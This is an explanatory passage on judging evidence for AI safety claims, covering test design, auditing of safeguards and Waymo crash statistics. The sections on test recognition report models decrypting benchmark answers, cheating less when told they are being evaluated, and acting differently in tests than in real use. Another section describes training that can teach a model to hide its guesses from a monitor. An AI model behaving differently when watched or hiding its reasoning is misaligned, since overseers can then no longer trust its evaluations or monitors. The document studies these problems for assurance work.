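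If a good safeguard would pass the company's test 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3. Updating a belief means multiplying its odds by this ratio. Someone who gave C a probability of 0.5 before the test, or odds of 1 to 1, would give it odds of 3 to 1 after a pass, which is a probability of 0.75.

The test may be easier to pass than that. Many of the prompts mention a large number of tablets, so a filter that forwards any question containing a large number would do well without using any information about medicines. If a bad safeguard would pass 70% of the time, the same result is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works.

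| | Hard to pass for the wrong reason | Easy to pass for the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| P(E \| C) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(E \| ¬C) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.3 |
| Good's measure (base 10) | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim measure | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Probability of C, starting from 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The safeguard's score is the same in both columns. The columns differ only in how often a bad safeguard would have achieved that score, and reporting the score more precisely would not reveal that rate.

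These measures describe a change in belief. An engineer who was already 90% sure of the safeguard would be 92% sure after the easy test. If the company announced that it was "92% confident after testing", readers would think the test had produced confidence that came almost entirely from the engineer's earlier opinion.

A strong result for one part of a claim doesn't support the rest. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines the claim that monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within one day. Evidence that monitoring detects attacks doesn't show that it does so within a day. Assessors can set that doubt aside while they weigh the evidence on detection, but they have to come back to it. If the doubt is significant and nobody can remove or reduce it, the case has failed. The medication company has a similar problem if its safeguard correctly identifies a dangerous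 question but the pharmacist doesn't answer until the next morning.

### Why a different kind of test adds more than a repeat

After one successful test, the company might write another 2,000 prompts from similar templates and test the safeguard again. This would narrow the confidence interval around the miss rate but add little support for the safety claim.

The reason follows from the rules of probability. Call the two results E₁ and E₂. Given E₁, there are two ways to write the probability that C is true and E₂ also occurs:

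```
P(C | E₁ and E₂) × P(E₂ | E₁)  =  P(E₂ | C and E₁) × P(C | E₁)
```

Dividing both sides by P(E₂ | E₁) and P(C | E₁) gives:

```
P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁)  =  P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)
```

The left side is the factor by which the second result raises the probability of C. The right side is large when the second result would be surprising given only the first, but expected if C is also known to be true.

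After the harder test, the company's probability for C is 0.75. A safeguard that passed once will very likely pass a near copy of the test, whatever its reason for passing. If the chance of a second pass is 99% when C is true and 95% when C is false, the overall chance is 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.98. A second pass then multiplies the probability of C by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, which raises it from 0.75 to about 0.76.

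Pharmacists could write a different kind of test, using conversations in which the dose becomes clear only after several messages, with the spelling mistakes a worried person might make on a phone. A safeguard that only looks for large numbers would often fail this test. If the chance of passing is 0.9 when C is true and 0.3 when it is false, the overall chance of passing is 0.75. A pass then multiplies the probability of C by 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, raising it from 0.75 to 0.90.

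Two tests can look different and still share a weakness. If the pharmacists' conversations also mention only tablets, a safeguard that ignores patches will pass both. The company should choose its second test by listing the ways a bad safeguard could have passed the first.

### The objection that the numbers are subjective

The figure of 0.3 for P(E | ¬C) is someone's opinion rather than a measurement, because nobody has built many bad safeguards and counted how many pass. Methods that calculate confidence in an entire case have a poor record too. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such methods and, by altering the original examples, found that every one could give implausible results.

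Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of this. They advise against making a numerical score a rigid criterion for accepting evidence, and expect most assessors to apply the ideas informally. They also calculate overall confidence only after people have judged the argument sound on other grounds. But they see value in using several measures, because assessors have to make different judgements for each one. To use Good's measure, for example, assessors have to consider how the result could have come about if the claim were false.

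Asking for P(E | ¬C) can expose a disagreement that a shared conclusion would hide. An engineer and a pharmacist may both call the company's test "reasonably convincing", yet the engineer gives 0.3 and the pharmacist 0.7. They disagree about whether a safeguard with no information about medicines could pass. To find out, the engineer writes a crude filter that forwards any question containing a number above five and runs it on the 2,000 prompts. If the filter misses only a few, the pharmacist was right, and the company needs a better test.

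Using numbers can also show that one person's opinions conflict. John Maynard Keynes proposed comparing P(C | E) with P(C), and by the laws of probability P(C | E)/P(C) equals P(E | C)/P(E). Suppose the engineer starts with P(C) at 0.5 and accepts the figures of 0.9 and 0.3. P(E) is then 0.6, and P(E | C)/P(E) is 1.5. If the engineer now claims to be 90% sure of the safeguard, P(C | E)/P(C) is 1.8. The two ratios should be equal, so at least one of the engineer's figures has to change.

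The 0.75 figure still depends on inputs that someone chose, so it isn't a fact about the safeguard. The exercise is worthwhile when it leads to an experiment like the crude filter, but it does harm if the assurance case reports 0.75 without recording who chose the inputs.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property people say it measures. The idea comes from psychological and educational testing. A mathematics exam full of long written problems partly measures reading, so a low mark may reflect weak mathematics in one pupil and weak reading in another. Specialists in that field came to treat validity as depending on how people interpret and use a score, so the same exam can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another.

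Tests of language models raise the same problem, often with vaguer properties such as "reasoning" or "safety". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed 445 benchmark articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined the property, chose the tasks and scored the answers, which undermined the claims drawn from the results. They warn that a weak link between task and property can misdirect research and leave policy without solid evidence, and they provide a checklist for benchmark designers. The review judged published articles, so it can't establish how wrong any particular score is.

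Sometimes a model reaches the right answer in a way unrelated to the property being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which a model recognised that it was taking a particular web research test and decrypted the answers.

All 2,000 prompts in the medication test describe dangerous doses, so a safeguard that forwarded every question would get a perfect score without being able to tell dangerous doses from harmless ones. In use, it would send pharmacists many harmless questions, which would delay their answers to urgent ones. The company also needs to test the safeguard on prompts about harmless doses and report how many it forwards.

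Pairs of prompts would test recognition more directly. One pair might ask about two tablets of a drug and about twelve. Another might keep the number the same and change the drug, so that the dose is safe in one prompt and dangerous in the other. A safeguard that reacts only to numbers will treat both prompts in the second pair the same way. If the safeguard reliably distinguishes the prompts in such pairs, and its decisions match those of pharmacists who judged the prompts without seeing its answers, the company has good grounds for using the word "recognises".

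### Models that recognise a test

Even well-designed prompts may mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In every model, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is evidence only that the models have information they could use to detect a test, because the probe may have picked up differences in wording that never affect their behaviour.

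How often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable measure of whether it recognizes tests. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute asked two of Anthropic's models, after an interaction, whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. Yet Opus 4.5 raised the possibility unprompted 11.0% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. Someone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

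The effect on behaviour is harder to predict. At OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether AI agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of the programming tool Codex. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). People usually worry about the opposite, that models will behave better when tested. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

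The models' guesses about the purpose of the test appear to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, Infobae reports, and in 22.8% of attempts in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because a model that suspects a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct purpose and naming an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with real use, in which the situations were only approximately matched.

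A small experiment on a newer model found a shift in the more familiar direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this result comes from one task. The result is compatible with the OpenAI study because the added line tells the model both that it is in a benchmark and what the benchmark measures.

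Developers' own reports don't yet settle how large the effect of evaluation awareness is. Anthropic reported that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts from an automated audit contained internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The same difficulty arises with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (thezvi) finds much higher awareness than before and mixed evidence about its effect.

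For the medication company, the worst possibility is that the model behaves carefully only in tests. In the earlier figures, a bad safeguard passes 30% of the time. Suppose the model recognises the test half the time, and a bad safeguard then passes as often as a good one, at 90%. The probability that a bad safeguard passes, P(E | ¬C), becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, so a belief that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.6 instead of 0.75. If the model instead behaves worse in tests, as in the OpenAI study, the company may reject a safeguard that would have worked well.

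The company has to measure this gap rather than assume its direction. It could, for instance, have pharmacists review a random sample of real questions, including ones the safeguard didn't forward, and compare the miss rate with the test's. It also has to repeat the comparison when the model changes. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, and that models can recognize even simulations built from real conversations when simulated tools respond inconsistently. A study showing that last year's model couldn't tell the company's prompts from real questions is therefore little evidence that this year's model can't.

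### When training changes the measure

A result can also lose its meaning when training targets what is being measured. Suppose the medication assistant writes out its reasoning before it answers, and sometimes writes there that it is guessing a dose instead of looking it up. Engineers count these statements and train the assistant with a penalty for each one, and the count falls by half.

Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would see a large improvement. The assistant would indeed be admitting to fewer guesses, but that doesn't show that it guesses less often. It can reduce the count by looking up more doses or by not disclosing its guesses, and the penalty rewards both.

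The penalty raises P(E | ¬C) because it makes a sharp fall in admitted guesses much less surprising in an assistant that still guesses as often as before. The company needs a separate check on what the assistant does, such as a log of the doses it looked up.

In its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which thezvi quotes, Google states that it avoids training directly against its monitors so that it can still monitor the model's written reasoning. The medication company has the same reason not to train the admissions away. Doing so would remove a warning sign without showing whether the assistant had become any more accurate.

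### When expert judgement counts

Several assumptions in the company's argument depend on knowledge that no test supplies. Someone has to decide which doses are dangerous and whether the prompts resemble what frightened people type. An expert's judgement counts as interpretive evidence when it addresses a specific assumption of this kind, falls within the expert's competence, and comes with reasons another expert could dispute.

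A pharmacist who writes "the assistant seems safe to me" only repeats the company's conclusion. It would be more useful to write that the prompts leave out skin patches, and that people often forget to remove an old patch before applying a new one. This counts against the company, but it identifies an assumption that is probably false. The pharmacist has no special authority on whether a language model can recognise a test, so the company needs someone else to judge that.

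The record should let a reader see what the expert judged and on what basis.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | If the safeguard did not recognise dangerous doses, how likely is it that it would still miss 4 or fewer of these prompts? |
| Expert and interests | A hospital pharmacist with 12 years' experience, paid by the company for two days |
| Material seen | All 100 templates and a sample of 300 real questions, but not the test results |
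| Answer | About 0.7, and no lower than 0.5 |
| Reasons | Most templates contain a large number, which a crude filter could detect |
| What would change the answer | A crude filter that fails on these prompts |
| Date and version | 8 February 2027, prompt set 1 |

The pharmacist answered four days before the test, so the result could not have influenced the answer. An expert who already knows that the safeguard did well may overestimate how demanding the prompts are.

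If the company consults several experts, it should ask them separately before they talk to each other, and keep every answer. If three experts give 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, the average is about 0.47, which none of them believes, and the third may have noticed something the others missed. The company should also replace guesses with measurements when measuring is quick. An engineer can write the crude filter and run it on all 2,000 prompts in an afternoon, so nobody needs to rely on the pharmacist's guess about how it would perform.

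## Implementation evidence: showing that a safeguard is in place and working

Suppose the medication company has good evidence that safeguard 2.3 recognises dangerous doses. The safeguard still can't help someone whose question never reaches it, or who asks while it is switched off. The claim that the safeguard is active for all users therefore needs evidence from the live service.

Financial auditors face a similar problem. A company may require two managers to approve every large payment, and the auditor has to find out whether this rule, which auditors call a control, prevents errors in the accounts. Auditing standards concern accounts rather than AI, but their way of dividing up the problem works well for a safeguard.

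### Design, existence and operation

Auditors check whether a control is well designed, whether it exists, and whether it worked throughout the audit period. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 315 (Revised July 2020)* (2020), the UK version of the international standard ISA 315, covers the first two checks. A control is well designed if it can prevent errors, or detect and correct them, alone or together with other controls. It exists if the company has it and uses it. Auditors evaluate the design first, because there is little point in confirming that a company uses a control that could never work.

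The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022) covers operating effectiveness, which is whether the control worked throughout the period. It requires auditors to find out how the company applied the control at relevant times, how consistently, and who or what applied it. A test on a single day is not enough if they intend to rely on the control for a whole year.

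| Question | Evidence for the medication safeguard | What the company may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Is the design sound? | A plan in which every question passes through the safeguard and a pharmacist is always on duty | The safeguard could work if the company builds and runs it as planned |
| Does it exist? | On 1 March 2027 an auditor finds it switched on in the web app and sees it forward a question | The company was using the safeguard in the web app on that date |
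| Did it work throughout the period? | Logs and repeated live tests from March to August | The safeguard worked as specified in the web app over those six months, apart from any listed exceptions |

The medication safeguard has an automated part, which forwards questions, and a human part, the pharmacist who answers them. Evidence that a manual control existed at one moment does not show that it worked at other times, so an auditor who sees a pharmacist reply promptly on a Tuesday morning still doesn't know what happens on Saturday night. Auditors may test an automated control only once and then check how the company controls changes, because they expect software to behave consistently until someone changes it. This is reasonable for a fixed calculation in accounting software, but riskier for a service that spreads questions across many servers.

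A lack of complaints doesn't show that the safeguard works either. Under ISA 330, auditors who find no errors in the accounts cannot treat that as evidence that the controls are effective, since staff may have made no mistakes that year. Likewise, a month may pass without complaints because few people asked about dangerous doses, or because those who received bad advice didn't realise it.

### What SOC 2 reports cover

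Companies that sell online services often pay an accounting firm for a SOC 2 report, which describes a system and gives the firm's opinion on its controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a specified date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually 6 to 12 months according to Wolters Kluwer (2022).

A Type 2 report includes the auditor's tests and their results (Blanco-Best, 2022, *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*), so a reader can see what the auditor did. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an auditor samples former employees and confirms that the company revoked their access. For the medication safeguard, an auditor could sample changes to its settings and confirm that someone had approved each one.

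The SOC 2 criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. None specifically covers advice on medicine doses, so the medication company could obtain a favourable Type 2 report that doesn't mention its safeguard. Readers can check for the safeguard in the report's list of controls.

They should also check what the auditor left out. METR evaluates AI models and rents its computing from Amazon Web Services. It needs Amazon's controls to work in order to meet its own commitments, but the auditor for METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) did not examine them. The rules allow this exclusion, which Blanco-Best calls the carve-out method. If the medication company's auditor excluded the supplier of the company's model in the same way, the report would not cover the part of the service that writes the answers.

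A report is also only as reliable as the audit behind it. AICPA, the accountants' institute that sets the SOC standards, says in *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor.

### Six forms of proof

The table ranks six types of evidence from weakest to strongest, by how well each can show that the safeguard works in the live service.

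| Form of proof | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | The company intended to run the safeguard | Staff may not follow the policy |
| Staff interview | An employee believes the safeguard is running | The employee may be mistaken, or may know only part of the service |
| Screenshot | A settings page showed "on" at one moment | The page may belong to a test system, and images are easy to crop or edit |
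| Configuration record | The setting was on for particular servers and dates | Questions may reach the model by a route that avoids the safeguard |
| Operating log | The safeguard ran on the questions in the log | Questions that bypass the safeguard may also bypass the log |
| Auditor's own re-run on the live system | The live safeguard forwarded these questions on this date | It covers only the routes and times that the auditor tried |

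This order follows from principles in the auditing standards. Asking staff is never enough by itself to test whether a control works. Combining interviews with an inspection of records, or with the auditor's own re-run of the control, may give more assurance than combining them with observation, because an observation applies only to the moment it is made. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of public companies in the United States, treats evidence that auditors obtain directly as more reliable than indirect evidence, and original documents as more reliable than copies. A screenshot supplied by the company is weak on both grounds, so it would be better for the auditor to log in and export the settings.

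A re-run is better evidence than a log that the safeguard gives the right result, but a log can cover every night in August. The auditor could send test questions through every interface on unannounced dates, using ordinary user accounts, and rely on the log between tests. Pharmacists need some way to recognise the test questions so that they don't spend time on them, but any label should be somewhere the model cannot read it, since models may behave differently when they detect a test.

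To check for questions that bypassed the safeguard, the company can apply Brömme's measure of a log's completeness, using a count of incoming questions taken outside the safeguard. If the interfaces received 200,000 questions in March and the safeguard's log contains 170,000, the other 30,000 either bypassed the safeguard or went unrecorded.

### What 60 clean records can show

Suppose the company runs 40 servers and saves each server's settings once a day. In the six months from 1 March 2027 this produces 7,360 configuration records. An auditor chooses 60 at random and finds the safeguard switched on in all of them.

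The calculation for a test without misses works here too. If *p* is the share of records in which the safeguard is off, its upper limit at 95% confidence is:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049
```

The safeguard could therefore have been off in up to about 4.9% of the records, equivalent to about 360 days of one server's operation. If one server had run without the safeguard for the whole six months, its records would make up 2.5% of the total, and a sample of 60 would include none of them about 22% of the time.

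If the auditor had found one exception among the 60, the upper limit would have been about 7.7%. Under ISA 330 the auditor would also have to investigate the exception's cause and its possible consequences. One server that lost its settings for an hour after a restart is a smaller problem than an update that switches off the safeguard on every server it reaches.

The company would need about 300 clean records to lower the limit to 1%. But a simple program can check all 7,360, and the auditing standard allows auditors to test a whole population with software instead of taking a sample. Sampling is more useful for checks that need a person's judgement, such as whether a pharmacist's reply was correct.

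Even checking every record covers only the servers that produce records. If an older phone app reaches the model through a server that isn't on the company's list, all 7,360 records can show no problems while the app's users have no protection.

### How a small gap can dominate the miss rate

Suppose the older phone app carries 15% of dangerous-dose questions and has no safeguard. Without it, the model fails to refer 40% of these questions to a pharmacist. If the tested miss rate of 0.2% holds everywhere else, the overall miss rate is:

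```
(0.85 × 0.2%) + (0.15 × 40%) = 0.17% + 6% ≈ 6.2%
```

This is about 31 times the tested rate. If people ask 10,000 questions about dangerous doses a month, the service misses about 617 of them instead of 20, and 600 of the misses come from the older app. Even a perfect safeguard in the other interfaces would prevent only the remaining 17, so engineers could prevent far more misses by working on the older app than by improving the safeguard's test score.

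Because of the gap, the safeguard is not active for all users. The company's detailed claim of a miss rate no higher than 1% can still be true, since it covers only the web app. For the 1% limit to hold across the whole service, unprotected interfaces could carry no more than about 2% of dangerous-dose questions.

The company could estimate the 40% figure by running its test prompts with the safeguard switched off. The 15% must be the app's share of dangerous-dose questions, which may differ from its share of users. Older people may keep their phones for longer and take more medicines, so an app with 5% of the users could receive 15% of the dangerous-dose questions.

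### Faults in Anthropic's live service

A service can also develop faults after passing its tests. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the model (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, and unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests.

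These percentages understate how many people encountered the fault. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected repeatedly, because follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server as the first. The rate also varied between platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. An auditor who had tested the model only through Google's platform would almost certainly have missed the problem.

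Another fault began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The remaining fault came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the hardware, and could exclude the most likely next word from the model's options. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround in late August. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the fault behaved differently when debugging tools were on. A single successful re-run would therefore have been poor evidence that the service was working.

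Before the incident, Anthropic's engineers ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, did spot checks and released changes to small groups of users first. Their evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

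The postmortem is about the quality of answers and does not report that any safeguard failed. But a safeguard that runs on only some servers depends on the same kind of routing, so the medication company should repeat its live tests after a change to load balancing, even if nobody has changed the safeguard.

### Linking the evidence to the version in use

Sometimes a change bypasses the process that is supposed to control it. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone altered the prompt that guides the replies of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. The new prompt directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, according to the company's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that Grok's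 replies that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that whoever made the change had circumvented its existing review process.

An auditor who had read xAI's policy and interviewed its reviewers might have concluded that the process was sound and in use. Checking a sample of reviewed changes wouldn't have revealed this one, because it had skipped review. To find such a change, an auditor has to compare the prompt running in the live system with the last approved version. The medication company could do this automatically every hour by comparing a checksum of the live safeguard's files and settings with the checksum of the version it tested.

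xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks on changes by employees and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publication lets outsiders read a prompt, but they still need evidence that the live chatbot is using it. There was also an earlier incident. In February a co-founder of xAI had blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change when Grok briefly censored certain sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. After two such changes in about three months, a reviewer should ask for evidence that the new checks have worked over a period.

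Approved changes can also invalidate earlier evidence. Under ISA 330, a change that lets a company obtain a new report from its system probably doesn't affect earlier evidence, but a change that makes the system calculate data differently does. The medication company can base workable rules on the same distinction.

| Change | What the company should redo | Evidence it can keep using |
|---|---|---|
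| A new monthly report drawn from the log | Nothing | All of it |
| A new model, safeguard version, prompt or setting | The safeguard test and the live re-runs | The list of interfaces and routes, if they are the same |
| A new interface, host or load-balancing rule | Live re-runs through every affected route | The test result, if the model and its settings are the same |
| New logging software | The comparison with a separate count of questions | Earlier logs, for the period they cover |
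| A new rota for pharmacists | A sample of reply times, including nights and weekends | Evidence about automatic forwarding |

After the model changes in April, the March log still describes what happened in March, but the company can't use it to support a claim about May.

Evidence also becomes outdated over time, even when nothing has changed. Auditors must retest an unchanged control at least every third audit, or in every audit if it addresses a significant risk. The stricter rule suits this safeguard because someone could be injured if it misses a question about a dangerous dose.

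### Why a working safeguard may not reduce harm

Organisations seldom show that their controls change what happens to people. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that took part in an international reporting scheme for AI. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes. The update also cites research showing that even leading firms with formal safety frameworks often have no system for linking incidents to their safety documents.

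Suppose the medication company closes the gap in the older app and shows that its safeguard forwarded 99.8% of dangerous-dose questions through every interface for six months. The safeguard's log records each forwarded question as a success, even when forwarding it may not have helped the person who asked. Some people will already have taken the tablets. Others will tire of waiting for the pharmacist and ask a different chatbot. Some would have phoned a pharmacist straight away without the assistant, so the service may only have delayed them.

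## Outcome evidence: measuring what happens in real use

The medication company's log doesn't cover what happens after the pharmacist, so a claim about harm needs other records. The table shows the six parts of such a claim for the assistant and for Waymo, a driverless taxi company with an unusually detailed public crash record.

| Part | Medication assistant | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Defined harm | Hospital treatment after a wrong dose | A crash that injures anyone, inside or outside the taxi |
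| Count | Users who needed such treatment | About 182 crashes |
| Exposure | Dangerous-dose questions | 271.3 million driverless miles |
| Comparison group | Similar people still waiting for access | Human drivers in the same areas |
| Way of finding cases | Phone calls to everyone who asked, plus hospital records | Crash reports that a federal regulator requires |
| Follow-up period | Seven days after the question | Up to Waymo's initial report of the crash |

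Each part can change the result. If the company followed up for only one day, for example, it would miss much of the liver damage from paracetamol overdoses, which can take several days to appear.

### Why a count of incidents needs a measure of exposure

Suppose the company receives 3 injury reports one year and 6 the next. The rate of reports per question doubled if people asked the same number of questions in both years, but fell by a third if they asked three times as many in the second year. The company needs to know how many questions people asked to tell whether the rate rose or fell.

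Exposure can change quickly. Waymo's total driverless mileage rose from 56.7 million miles in January 2025 to 271.3 million in June 2026. At a constant crash rate, its total number of crashes would have grown almost fivefold.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving. This doesn't require exposure data, so the paper can cover every company that files crash reports, including those that don't publish mileage. But the mix doesn't show how often each type happens per mile. In Waymo's latest figures, crashes in which the front of one vehicle hits the rear of another make up almost half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers, even though Waymo's taxis have 48% fewer of these crashes per mile.

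Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. Police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make the taxis look much worse than they are.

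### How Waymo compares its crashes with human driving

The main peer-reviewed study, by Waymo's own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and its mileage from the company's website. For human drivers, they used police crash records and state estimates of miles driven, restricted to the same types of vehicle and road and to the places where Waymo operated.

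The human benchmark varies widely by location. According to Waymo's safety page, it is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below the Phoenix one. Risk also varies within a city, so the researchers gave more weight to human crash rates in the areas where Waymo drives most. They couldn't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

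The study divided crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark (95% interval: 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). Waymo also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians, and significantly fewer single-vehicle and secondary crashes. No type was significantly worse than the benchmark, though this is weak reassurance for rare types. In the latest data, for example, Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected from the benchmark, a gap that chance could easily explain.

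Waymo's page now covers 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The approximate counts below follow from its published rates and percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate crashes, Waymo and benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 and 58 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 182 and 1,023 |
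| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 79 and 436 |

The first row is the most striking and the least certain. For a count of 3, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is right. Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and it classifies a crash as "unknown" if it can't obtain the report in time. If five such crashes later turned out to be serious, the count would rise to 8, and the reduction would be smaller but still a large 86%.

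### Objections to the comparison

Waymo did the research and supplied both the crash reports and the mileage. It replies that the data are public, the methods have passed peer review, and NHTSA can investigate inconsistent reporting. This answers part of the objection, because outsiders can check the calculations and dispute the choice of benchmark, but they can't use Waymo's downloads to find a crash that Waymo left out. Insurance claims help as a second source of data. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall.

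Another objection is that the human benchmark includes people who were drunk, distracted or driving old cars, so beating it may seem a low standard. Waymo replies that the comparison measures its effect on driving as it is now. In the Swiss Re study, the reduction in injury claims was still 90% when the comparison group was limited to newer cars, which addresses the objection about old cars but not the one about drunk drivers. Professional drivers would be a more demanding comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless taxis in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, but at the time Waymo had reported only about one million driverless pilot miles. Waymo says that no public data yet support such a comparison across a wide range of outcomes. The evidence therefore supports "fewer injury crashes than average driving in these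 places" better than "safer than a sober, attentive taxi driver".

Waymo's researchers also raised the human benchmark for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of such crashes never reach the police. Without this correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to about 74%. Waymo's rate is still lower than the human one, and the airbag comparison, which has no such correction, shows a reduction similar to the corrected 82%.

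Some of Waymo's vehicles are empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the taxi, so the similar reduction in airbag crashes makes it unlikely that empty seats explain most of the benefit.

The objection that the figures combine many versions of the software is harder to answer. Waymo groups the versions because smaller samples would give less certain results. The reductions have been stable so far. Waymo's *From the road* (March 2026) reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 83% fewer with airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any injury over 170 million miles. But the newer total includes those miles, so similar percentages don't show that the latest version performs as well as earlier ones. Waymo bases its claim that a new version is safe enough on a safety case completed before release, and uses crash data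 afterwards to check whether that process worked.

The figure of "841 fewer" injury crashes compares Waymo with human drivers covering the same distance, but some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. Each Waymo mile carries about 18% of the injury-crash risk of a human-driven mile, so the service reduces the total number of injury crashes as long as more than about 18% of its miles replace human driving. That seems likely for a taxi service, but we can't confirm it from the crash data.

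### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical test. The calculation uses the same rule as a safety test without a miss. Suppose human drivers have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is in the region of the US national figure. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles would be approximately:

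```
e^(−1.09 × n / 100,000,000)
```

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 275 million miles. If a fleet drives this far without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

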